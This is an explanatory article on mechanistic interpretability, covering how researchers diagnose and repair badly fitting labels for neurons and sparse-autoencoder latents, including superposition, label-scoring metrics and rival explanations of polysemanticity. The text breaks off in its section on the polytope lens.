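# When a Feature Label Fits Badly: Redescribing the Feature or Splitting It into Several

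## A label that fits badly, and the possible responses

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Much of the work is labelling. A researcher, or nowadays another AI model, looks at the inputs that make one small part of the network respond most strongly and writes a short description of them, such as "dog heads" or "legal clauses". People use these labels to search a network for a concept, to watch for it while the network runs, or to change how the network behaves. Many of the labels fit badly, either because the person or model writing the label described the part wrongly or because the part was a poor thing to describe in the first place, which needs a different fix from rewriting the label.

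A well-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A researcher who had seen only a few of the cat pictures might label it "cat detector". After finding that it also responds to cars, they could look for a property that cats and car fronts share, or change the label to "cats or car fronts". They could also stop trying to label the neuron and look instead for separate cat and car signals spread across its layer.

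### Neurons, features and labels

A neuron is a simple computing element in a layer of a network. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result. In InceptionV1, this function turns negative totals into zero. The result is called the neuron's activation for that input, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is high.

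A layer of 512 neurons turns every input into 512 activations, which one can picture as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. Olah and colleagues proposed that the meaningful variables inside a network, which they call features, correspond to directions. A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction, and sometimes it lines up with a feature. When it doesn't, a researcher who labels the layer neuron by neuron isn't labelling the features.

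A unit is the neuron or learned direction (described below) that a researcher labels. The label is a natural-language description of what the unit responds to or represents. A unit's cases are the distinct kinds of input that activate it. For example, the cases for 4e:55 are cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Misfit is a measured mismatch between the behavior predicted from the label and the unit's actual behavior.

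### Polysemantic units and the superposition hypothesis

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, uses a stricter definition. It also requires that changing the neuron's activation should affect the network's behaviour in connection with each concept.

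The word "apparently" matters because whether two concepts are unrelated is a human judgement. Calling a neuron "polysemantic" only describes what someone saw when they looked at the cases, and doesn't explain how the neuron came to be that way.

Superposition is one explanation. On this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which can work as long as few features are active at once. If so, some neurons must be polysemantic, because there are fewer neurons than features. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways in which neurons could look polysemantic even in a layer with more than enough dimensions for its features. In one of them, there are no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons.

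Bricken and colleagues give a small example of a network with a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours this polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. Yet there is no superposition, because nothing later in the network distinguishes A from B. The network never stored them as two features, so the neuron has no separate A and B parts for a researcher to find.

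The example is artificial and does not show that superposition is rare. According to the essay, superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity, and the essay gives no confirmed case of another cause in a real model. Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in late 2026, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), however, state without qualification in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of automated labelling, that polysemanticity is a consequence of superposition. Anyone who starts from that premise has assumed, before testing, that a badly labelled neuron needs splitting.

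### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for splitting is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the approximation as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of the layer's activations on one input, **b** is a fixed bias, each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(**x**) is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is present. An encoder computes the fᵢ from **x**. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and real activations and penalizes the total size of the fᵢ, so most of them are zero on any given input. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its activation. The dictionary can have far more entries than the layer has neurons. Bricken and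 colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).

Somebody has to interpret and label a latent, just as they would a neuron, and that label can also fit badly.

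### What each response changes

The word "feature" has caused some confusion in this literature. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, points out that Olah and colleagues use it both for things inside the network (features "connected by weights") and for things in the picture, such as a dog's head. Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it stands for. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. For 4e:55, the neuron is a proposed vehicle and "cat" is a proposed content.

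Redescription keeps the vehicle and changes the content. It is the right repair when the neuron was a fair thing to label but the researcher misread it. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, which the network detects in separate pathways before combining them. Someone who had seen only the left-facing examples might have labelled the unit "left-facing dog head". Responding to several cases does not in itself make a unit polysemantic, so this one needs a broader label, "dog head in any pose", and there is no reason to split it.

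To explain the unit, decomposition replaces it with several features, each with its own label. On this diagnosis, rewording "cat detector" would not have helped, because the network represents "cat" and "car" along two different directions and the neuron happens to contribute to both. Olah and colleagues favour a diagnosis of this kind for 4e:55, because they concluded from images generated to excite the neuron that it does not respond to some subtle property shared by cats and cars.

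A list label keeps the unit and describes it as responding to A or B, without identifying any new features. It is popular because it takes little effort and nearly always fits better than the single label it replaces. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that forcing one description on a neuron produces vague generalisations, and they built a system of cooperating AI agents that writes several. It averaged between about two and five and a half descriptions per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Liu and colleagues call this "decomposition", but their system splits only the description of the neuron and does not search for other directions in the layer.

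So a list label doesn't show whether the unit needs either of the other repairs, or which one. "Left-facing dog heads or right-facing dog heads" is a correct list that hides a single content. "Cats or car fronts" is also correct but may hide two representational vehicles. For the toy neuron that fires on A and B, the list is a complete description. All three labels have the same form, and a good fit to the unit's activations doesn't distinguish these cases.

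### How often labels fail

The best-known measurement comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired strongly and wrote a short explanation. A second step used that explanation alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8.

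The low scores were partly due to the labeller. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when it revised its explanations against possible counterexamples. OpenAI, where the team worked, also suggested in its announcement that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. The first case calls for decomposition and the second for redescription. A low score is equally compatible with both, so the results don't show that 98% of neurons are polysemantic.

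Automated labelling has since become much cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of this type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about $0.046 each. Their labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for labels written by people. These scores are correlations on text chosen mostly because it excites the neuron, so they are not directly comparable with the GPT-2 XL result. But if careful people also fall well short of a perfect score, a smarter labeller alone may not close the gap.

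Meanwhile, much of the field moved from neurons to latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source pipeline that labels latents and scores the results. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. By mid-2026, the main difficulty had shifted from finding latents to labelling them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes accurate labelling as the main bottleneck, with invented and over-general explanations widespread, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) adds that labels can miss a latent's effect on the model's output.

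*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) identifies latents that distinguish high-scoring from low-scoring summaries, then looks up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. Of 140 distinct latents, 36 had labels about numbers or quantities and 21 had labels about code or markup. Only a few labels related directly to judging a summary. One small language model wrote all of the labels from each latent's strongest examples. Looking up the labels cannot show whether they are wrong or whether the latents respond to numbers and code in general and happen to track quality in this one task.

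Some researchers have begun to work without unit labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to describe a layer's whole pattern of activation in words. That may suit someone who wants to know what a model is processing at a given moment, but watching or altering a particular unit still requires knowing what that unit represents.

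### What depends on the choice

If a monitoring alarm is wired to 4e:55 under the label "cat detector", cars will also set it off. With a list label, the operator would know to expect this but couldn't tell from the label whether a cat or a car had caused a particular alarm. If decomposition is right, the operator should monitor the cat direction instead of the neuron. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, so the same question arises for higher-stakes monitors.

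The problem is more serious for editing and steering. Steering means turning a unit up or down to change what the network does. Turning 4e:55 down to make the network ignore cats also reduces whatever the unit contributes to recognising cars. With a sound decomposition, one could subtract only the cat term, fᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ, from the sum and leave the car term in place. Mixed units also make it harder to trace how the network computes something. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 connections that no one can consider individually.

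OpenAI warned that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. The responses also lead to different predictions. Redescribing 4e:55 as a detector of, say, shiny rounded shapes implies that it will fire on a polished kettle. Neither the label "cats or car fronts" nor a decomposition into a cat feature and a car feature implies this, but the decomposition does imply that one could suppress the cat feature without changing how the network handles cars.

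## Measuring how the label fails

A poor score alone does not justify redescribing the feature or splitting it. The label may describe the right property in the wrong words, or a weak explainer (the person or model that writes the label) may have missed the pattern. The examples may have been unusual for the unit, and sometimes the scoring method is at fault. These problems come from how the label was written or tested, not from how the network represents cats and cars. The first step is to find out which inputs contradict the label and whether they still do on a repeat measurement.

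### Precision and recall

A label implies that the unit fires on every input that matches the label and on no others. Precision is the share of matching inputs that fire the unit. Recall is the share of firing inputs that match the label. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both are high.

A hypothetical unit fires on 100 of 1,000 pictures: 45 cat faces, 45 car fronts and 10 pictures with nothing obvious in common. Three possible labels for it perform as follows.

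| Label | Pictures that match | Of these, fire the unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sleek things | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cat faces or car fronts | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

"Cat faces" and "sleek things" both have an F1 of 0.60, but the first label is too narrow and the second too broad. The unit fires on almost every cat face, but cat faces make up less than half of the pictures it fires on. Nearly all of those pictures show sleek things, but the unit doesn't fire on 110 of the 200 sleek things. F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether to broaden or narrow a label. Plain accuracy is even less useful, because a label that matched no pictures would be correct for 900 of the 1,000, while "sleek things" is correct for 880.

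The list label scores much better, but it is longer. As with any list label, the score can't show whether the unit has one content or two, because the calculation uses only which pictures match the label and which ones make the unit fire.

Researchers also use "precision" and "recall" in two opposite ways. The definitions above follow *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which treats the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Others treat the unit as a detector of the labelled concept, which swaps the two terms.

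### Which scores detect both faults

Oikarinen and colleagues call the two faults "too specific" and "too generic". "Black cat" is too specific for a unit that fires on all cats, and "animals" is too generic for one that fires only on dogs. Their framework, NeuronEval, reduces nearly every published way of scoring a label to a comparison between two lists of numbers. One list contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other contains scores for how well each input matches the label, which come from human raters, an existing dataset or another model.

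Two tests check the scoring formulas on their own. The missing labels test starts with a label that fits a unit well and deletes a random half of its matches, which makes the label too specific. The extra labels test doubles the number of matches by adding random false ones, which makes the label too generic. A reliable score should fall in both tests. A formula passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulations of ideal units.

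Five of the 18 formulas passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall did not detect any of the labels that were too generic. AUC, which measures how well the label separates firing inputs from silent ones, was also unreliable at detecting them. Precision and the difference in mean activation between matching and non-matching inputs were weak at detecting labels that were too specific. Accuracy and rank correlation did badly on both tests.

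Most of these failures involve units that rarely fire. In the simulations, every formula except recall passed the extra labels test on units that fire on at least a tenth of inputs. For units that fire less often, the silent inputs dominate the calculation and the scores barely change. This is a problem for SAE latents, which rarely fire.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. F1 passes, but it gives the same score, 0.60, to "cat faces" and "sleek things", two labels with opposite faults. Correlation barely separates them either, at 0.61 and 0.58 respectively. Anyone who reports a single score should therefore also report precision and recall.

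Correlation itself fails the extra labels test when half of the examples are the unit's strongest and half are random, which is the mixture the GPT-2 XL study used to score its labels. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from five top excerpts and five random ones, so the wrong half of the label affects it only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%.

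Huang and colleagues checked 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences that matched the label, and they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on a mention of Thursday and fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores did not help identify the better labels (their correlation with F1 was −0.1), but the narrow range of scores left little room for a correlation. The study counted any activation above zero as firing, so a stricter cut-off would give different results.

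NeuronEval models a polysemantic unit as an OR that fires when concept A or concept B is present, so a label that names only A is too specific. "Cat faces" is too specific in this sense for the invented unit, but so is "left-facing dog head" for the dog-head unit in InceptionV1. High precision with low recall shows that the label covers only part of what fires the unit, not whether the rest belongs to the same concept. The framework leaves this open, since Oikarinen and colleagues allow a single concept to be a combination such as "water OR river".

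### The bias of top activations

A label based only on a unit's top activations can be too specific or too broad. If the invented unit responds slightly more to cat faces than to car fronts, the top ten pictures may all show cats, and the label will leave out cars. The top ten also include no pictures that the unit doesn't respond to, so an explainer who writes "animals" won't see any animals that would show the label is too broad.

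In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018, that seemed to encode one simple concept but actually encoded something far more complex. The sentences that activated a neuron most in one dataset could suggest a completely different concept from those in another. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Oikarinen and colleagues think that looking only at top examples also contributed.

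Changing the dataset can make a unit that represents one broad concept look polysemantic, because each dataset samples a different part of that concept. It can also hide polysemanticity if the new dataset contains only one of the things the unit responds to.

Human evaluations have often had the same bias. Raters typically see a unit's top inputs and judge whether the label fits them, which measures recall alone. Also checking inputs that don't activate the unit is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that rating every image in their dataset for one unit and one label would cost about $600. They cut the number of ratings about 30-fold with importance sampling: they chose mostly inputs that activate the unit and that a low-compute model predicts will match the label, then reweighted the results to correct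 for that selection. A better way of combining several raters' answers cut the number roughly another fivefold.

Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal when a concept is rare. Suppose a rater with this error rate checks all 1,000 pictures for cat faces and makes mistakes at random. The rater will tick about 44 of the 50 real matches and about 124 of the other 950 pictures. The measured precision of "cat faces" then drops from 0.90 to about 0.28, so a label that is too specific also looks too generic.

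*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is an example of careful practice as of late 2026. It gives its explainer up to ten of a latent's top examples plus five from each quartile of the latent's nonzero activations, then tests the labels on separate articles. The test examples include random text on which the latent is inactive, and harder cases in which it is inactive but a latent with a similar direction fires. The harder cases are a good way to catch labels that are too generic, because random text seldom contains near misses.

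### Good units with bad labels

The framework in *FADE: Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to find out why a label fits a feature badly.

| Measure | Method | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes text from the label, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on it with those on random text | The wording is too imprecise, or the label is wrong |
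| Responsiveness | A language model rates natural text for the labelled concept, and the researchers compare activations with and without it | The concept makes little difference to the unit, perhaps because the label is too broad |
| Purity | On the same rated text, the researchers check whether high activations occur only with the concept | The unit also responds strongly to other things, and may be polysemantic |
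| Faithfulness | The researchers scale the unit's activation and look for more of the concept in the model's output | Changing the unit does not make the model produce the concept |

Purity is closer to recall than to precision as defined above, because Puri and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the concept. "Cat faces" would have low purity on the invented unit, since half of the firing comes from cars, but it would probably have high clarity. Ninety per cent of cat faces fire the unit and only about 6% of the other pictures do, so newly generated cat faces would fire it far more often than random pictures would.

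The measures are most useful in combination. One unit in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Text written from that label didn't activate the unit much, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural text that activated the unit contained the word "belt". The unit needed a more exact label. Another unit's label captured its main concept, but purity was low, and Puri and colleagues judged the unit to be polysemantic.

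*SAEExplainer* describes two labelling mistakes on Neuronpedia. One latent had a label about web development instructions, but text generated from that label produced no activation. A label about the programming language Dart worked much better. The other latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Each latent needed a single narrower label rather than a split into several.

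The choice of explainer made a large difference in the FADE experiments. Average purity was 0.73 for labels written by GPT-4o and 0.35 for labels written by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Someone who used only the small model could easily have mistaken bad labelling for widespread polysemanticity. Giving the explainer 50 examples instead of five helped much less, raising the average purity of latents from 0.67 to 0.71. Feldhus and Kopf warn that labels are sensitive to the prompt, and that even the same prompt can produce different labels.

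Labels with good prediction scores still had these problems. Puri and colleagues examined existing labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than the rest of the sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. They suspect that training the explainer to do well on simulation came at the expense of purity.

Latents had higher purity than neurons on average, but many had labels that were close to the right concept and still too imprecise to generate strongly activating text. Labels for a dictionary of about 65,000 latents also had lower clarity than those for one of about 16,000 (0.46 against 0.57). Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact content harder to describe.

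Low faithfulness is weaker evidence of a bad label. The average was about 0.17 for latents and 0.01 for neurons, so low values are normal. The measure also counts only increases in the concept, so it would miss a unit that suppresses it.

*SAEVerbalizer* reports a manual check of 200 random latents from one large dictionary. The top examples showed a coherent pattern for 45 of them, and 22 of those 45, about half, had inaccurate labels on Neuronpedia. The top examples for the other 155 were too mixed to reveal a pattern. Those latents are candidates for decomposition, but their top examples could also share a property that is hard to see or name.

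### Whether the score measures the label

A scorer can pass some tests of a label without reading it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test called fuzzing, in which a language model receives a label and short extracts with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In the GPT-2 tests stored on Neuronpedia, the software had put an average of 3.6 marks on extracts where the latent did not fire and 1.9 on extracts where it did. A rule that counted marks, and was given the number used on the extracts where the latent did not fire, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

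The study doesn't show that those models were counting marks or that published rankings are wrong. When Chen removed the difference, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the one original model Chen could rerun barely changed. Still, a high score on such a test is poor evidence for a label unless it beats every rule of this kind and collapses when the researcher substitutes another unit's label. One commercial scoring model passed the label-swapping check on extracts cut at random positions from ordinary text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it saw the right labels, and 0.013 when it saw shuffled ones.

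The random choice of examples is a bigger worry for anyone judging a single unit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored latents from two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the fraction of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. When they drew new examples, this fraction was about zero for simulation scores, so a latent's score on one draw didn't help predict how it would compare with other latents on the next. Detection, in which a model decides whether a whole extract should activate the unit, was the most stable method overall, but its fractions were only 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores across many latents stayed fairly steady, which hides the instability of individual scores.

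Purity was no better. The random draw accounted for more than 60% of its variation in both models, so a low purity score from one set of examples is weak evidence that a unit is polysemantic. Fuzzing scores changed substantially even when van der Ben and colleagues only paraphrased the label. It makes sense to repeat any of these measurements on several fresh draws, and preferably on more than one dataset, before redescribing or splitting a feature.

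The table gives a next test for each pattern of error. Low precision and low recall each count as real only if they persist across draws.

| Pattern of error | What it may mean | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The score changes greatly between draws, or a shuffled label does equally well | The measurement is unreliable | Draw new examples, remove cues that give away the answer, and score again |
| The label fits one dataset and not another | The examples came from a narrow range | Relabel from several datasets and the full range of activations |
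| High precision, low recall | The label is too specific: it names part of one broad content, or one of several contents | Sort the missed inputs into cases, then look for a single property that also predicts new inputs |
| Low precision, high recall | The label is too generic | Narrow it and test it on near misses |
| Low precision, low recall | The label is wrong, or the unit has no pattern that is easy to describe | Relabel with a stronger explainer |
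| Low clarity, but high responsiveness and purity | The label is close but inexact | Reword it and generate new inputs from the new wording |
| High precision and recall, but only for a list label | The unit may have one content or several | Test rival single labels on new inputs, and trace whether the network handles the cases separately |
| Good fit to inputs, low faithfulness | The unit has little effect, suppresses the concept, or affects something else | Turn the unit up and down and look for any change in the output |

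## Setting out the rival explanations of the misfit

When a label still fits badly on several fresh samples after a stronger explainer has rewritten it, many researchers attribute the misfit to superposition. They reason that since the unit responds to unrelated things, the network must be storing more features than it has neurons, so the unit needs splitting. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), for example, calls polysemanticity "a direct consequence of superposition".

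The valid inference is instead from superposition to polysemanticity, because, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, having more features than neurons forces neurons to be polysemantic. That doesn't establish which neurons are polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that one layer can contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, so even firm evidence of superposition in a layer wouldn't settle whether a particular badly labelled neuron is polysemantic.

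The rival explanations of a misfit require different repairs. Lawrence Chan's 2024 essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* sets out most of the explanations, and later work has added detail to some of them.

### One variable that people do not name

Chan's clearest example is a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A ReLU neuron, the kind that turns negative totals into zero, can't multiply its inputs together. But one can rewrite a product using only sums, differences and squares:

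$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. ReLU neurons can approximate a square with straight-line pieces. The crudest approximation adds two neurons, ReLU(x+y) and ReLU(−x−y), to form a V shape in place of the parabola. A small network can therefore multiply with some units that respond to x+y and others that respond to x−y. Chan trained a four-neuron network on the task and found qualitatively the same solution across random seeds, data distributions and training settings.

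A researcher who varies one number at a time will see the unit that computes ReLU(x+y) fire at (3, 0) and (0, 3), and may well give it the list label "x large or y large".

| Input (x, y) | Implied by "x large or y large" | Implied by "x+y" | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Fires | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | Fires | 3 | 3 |
| (3, −3) | Fires | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | Silent, if "large" means at least 3 | 4 | 4 |

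More examples like the first two would never separate the labels. The last two do, because the labels make different predictions for them. The list is wrong at (3, −3), where the unit does not fire, and at (2, 2), where it fires more strongly than at (3, 0). Redescription is the right repair because there is no superposition here: the problem has only two dimensions and the network has four neurons.

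A rival explanation, which splits the unit into two signed contributions, x and y, that add together, also gets every row of the table right. Chan accepts that it is partly a matter of perspective whether the natural features are x and y or x+y and x−y. In this network, the output favours x+y, because it combines the unit with its partner to approximate (x+y)² and never uses x or y alone. The example isn't wholly artificial, since Chan notes that a network trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face) seems to multiply wave-like components of its inputs partly in this way.

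A comment under the essay describes the same mistake with a less familiar quantity. A researcher who hasn't studied much thermodynamics examines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, roughly how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its overall state. The direction's activation rises when the system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two separated gases mix, so the researcher decides that it must be polysemantic. Melting ice would be a good test, because its entropy rises while its temperature stays constant and no gases mix, so the label "warming or mixing gases" implies no change in activation. Chan had been treating such cases as a mixing of natural concepts, but agreed in reply that the researcher's lack of understanding of the concept seemed more central.

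*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for concepts of this sort. It suggests writing "sentiment" with a subscript M when a model's concept resembles sentiment, as a reminder that the two probably differ in systematic ways. The one thing a feature represents can also be ordinary. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron that seems to combine two concepts may be responding to one word with two senses.

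An unnamed variable is easy to postulate, though. Postulating one is justified only if it implies something about inputs nobody has tried yet, as "x+y" does at (3, −3).

### Features that occur together

If two features nearly always appear together, a network may gain little by storing them separately. Chan suggests it may then use one neuron for a weighted combination of the two. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, six features came in three correlated pairs. When the features were common and correlated enough, the network represented only three, although its two dimensions had room for four.

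People may not notice the correlation. Chan mentions camera and processing artifacts in image datasets, which photographs of quite different objects could share. Other correlations seem easier to spot. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe neurons in CLIP, a model of images and text, that respond to pictures of spiders and to written references to Spider-Man. They call these disparate concepts, but the two are obviously connected and presumably appear together in the data.

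For SAE latents, it may be better to check how often features occur together than whether they are correlated. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives mixing from how often features co-occur, whether or not they are correlated. Two independent features that are each present in 80% of inputs have no correlation, but they occur together in 64% of inputs. Two features that always appear together, but only in 1% of inputs, are perfectly correlated but rarely co-occur. On this theory, the first pair is more likely to end up mixed.

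If this explanation is right for a unit, its cases should occur together in the training data, and later parts of the network should not distinguish between them. The repair is to name the combination, such as "beach" for a unit that responds to sand and sea, or to list the cases if no single word covers them. Splitting the unit would add a distinction that the network doesn't make. Chan doubts that joint representation explains the more obvious polysemantic neurons in language models, whose cases are almost certainly unrelated.

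### Fewer features than neurons, in a rotated basis

A layer can also hold its features separately, with room to spare, and still have polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, illustrate this with two features and two neurons. At first each feature has its own neuron. Rotating the two feature directions by 45° changes the activations to

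$$n_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where a and b are the strengths of the features. Both neurons now depend on both features, and the second rises with either, so it looks polysemantic. Yet the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost: (n₁ + n₂)/√2 gives back a exactly, and (n₂ − n₁)/√2 gives back b.

The algebra is the same as in the multiplication example, where redescription was the right repair. Here the right repair is decomposition, because we assume the network goes on to use a and b, not their sum. A researcher can't tell which of the two situations they are in by looking at the layer alone.

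*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point with three concepts. A system with one neuron each for "noun", "singular" and "animal" could instead spread every concept over all three neurons without changing its visible behaviour. In the paper's example, the first neuron would then respond to all three concepts, with values of 0.5, 1.5 and 6. The paper uses this to explain why one neuron in ResNet50, an image classifier, responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

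That explanation needs qualifying for a layer of ReLU neurons. The new code gives the second neuron a value of −3 for "noun", which a ReLU would turn into zero. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with the neurons' own axes. According to the paper, non-linear functions encourage this alignment, but not enough to eliminate polysemantic neurons.

Chan argues that a ReLU layer can end up misaligned because training often settles on a solution that is good enough but messy. The essay rates this among the most likely alternatives to superposition. Chan tested the idea on small networks that had to compute absolute values or combine pairs of true-or-false inputs, tasks that have a perfect solution aligned with the neurons. With many training settings, the networks got stuck with a small error. Much wider networks reached zero error but still tended to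 reach polysemantic solutions.

Redundancy is another reason one neuron can serve several features. Adler and colleagues found that small networks trained on logical formulas compute each feature on a group of neurons, and that these groups overlap. If a layer of ten neurons computes six features, each on three neurons, that makes 18 assignments across ten neurons. Some neurons must therefore serve more than one feature, even though there are more neurons than features.

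In the rotated case, one linear transformation of the layer should recover every feature, and the dictionary needs no more entries than the layer has neurons. Chan points out that research on "disentangled" representations usually assumes a small number of underlying variables, so its methods may work in this case but fail under superposition. Successfully splitting a neuron with such a method justifies the split but doesn't show that the layer is in superposition.

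### Superposition

If a layer is in superposition, no rotation can separate all of its overlapping feature directions, and other features interfere slightly when one is used.

To demonstrate superposition, a researcher has to recover more features than the layer has neurons. Shi and colleagues stress that neuron labels do not establish how many features there are or the angles between them. The features of a trained network are unknown, so the researcher must estimate their directions before counting them. Templeton and colleagues, whose dictionaries are among the largest, wrote that the theory "still isn't that tested" and thought it plausible that some features occupy curved surfaces of several dimensions rather than single directions.

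If the hypothesis is right for a unit, no single description will predict its behaviour on new inputs, and the whole layer's activations will distinguish cases that the unit's activation alone does not. The response is to decompose the layer's activations using a dictionary with more features than the layer has units.

### Meanings that change with strength

All the explanations so far assume that a direction means the same thing however strongly it is active. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, question this. Each ReLU neuron is on for inputs on one side of a flat boundary and off for inputs on the other. Together, the boundaries of many neurons cut the space of possible inputs into a vast number of flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Within one region the same neurons are on, so the network applies a single linear transformation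 plus a constant. Crossing a boundary switches a neuron on or off and changes the transformation, usually only slightly. They propose that a feature is a group of neighbouring regions with similar transformations.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tests whether direction alone carries meaning. It multiplies all the activations that a picture produces in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number, which changes the strength of the pattern but not its direction. If direction alone carried the meaning, the network should have given the picture the same label after scaling. Instead, scaling changed the label from cougar to cheetah, another big cat, but also from cougar to fire screen and from Shetland sheepdog to dishrag.

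Black and colleagues tested three predictions, with mixed results:

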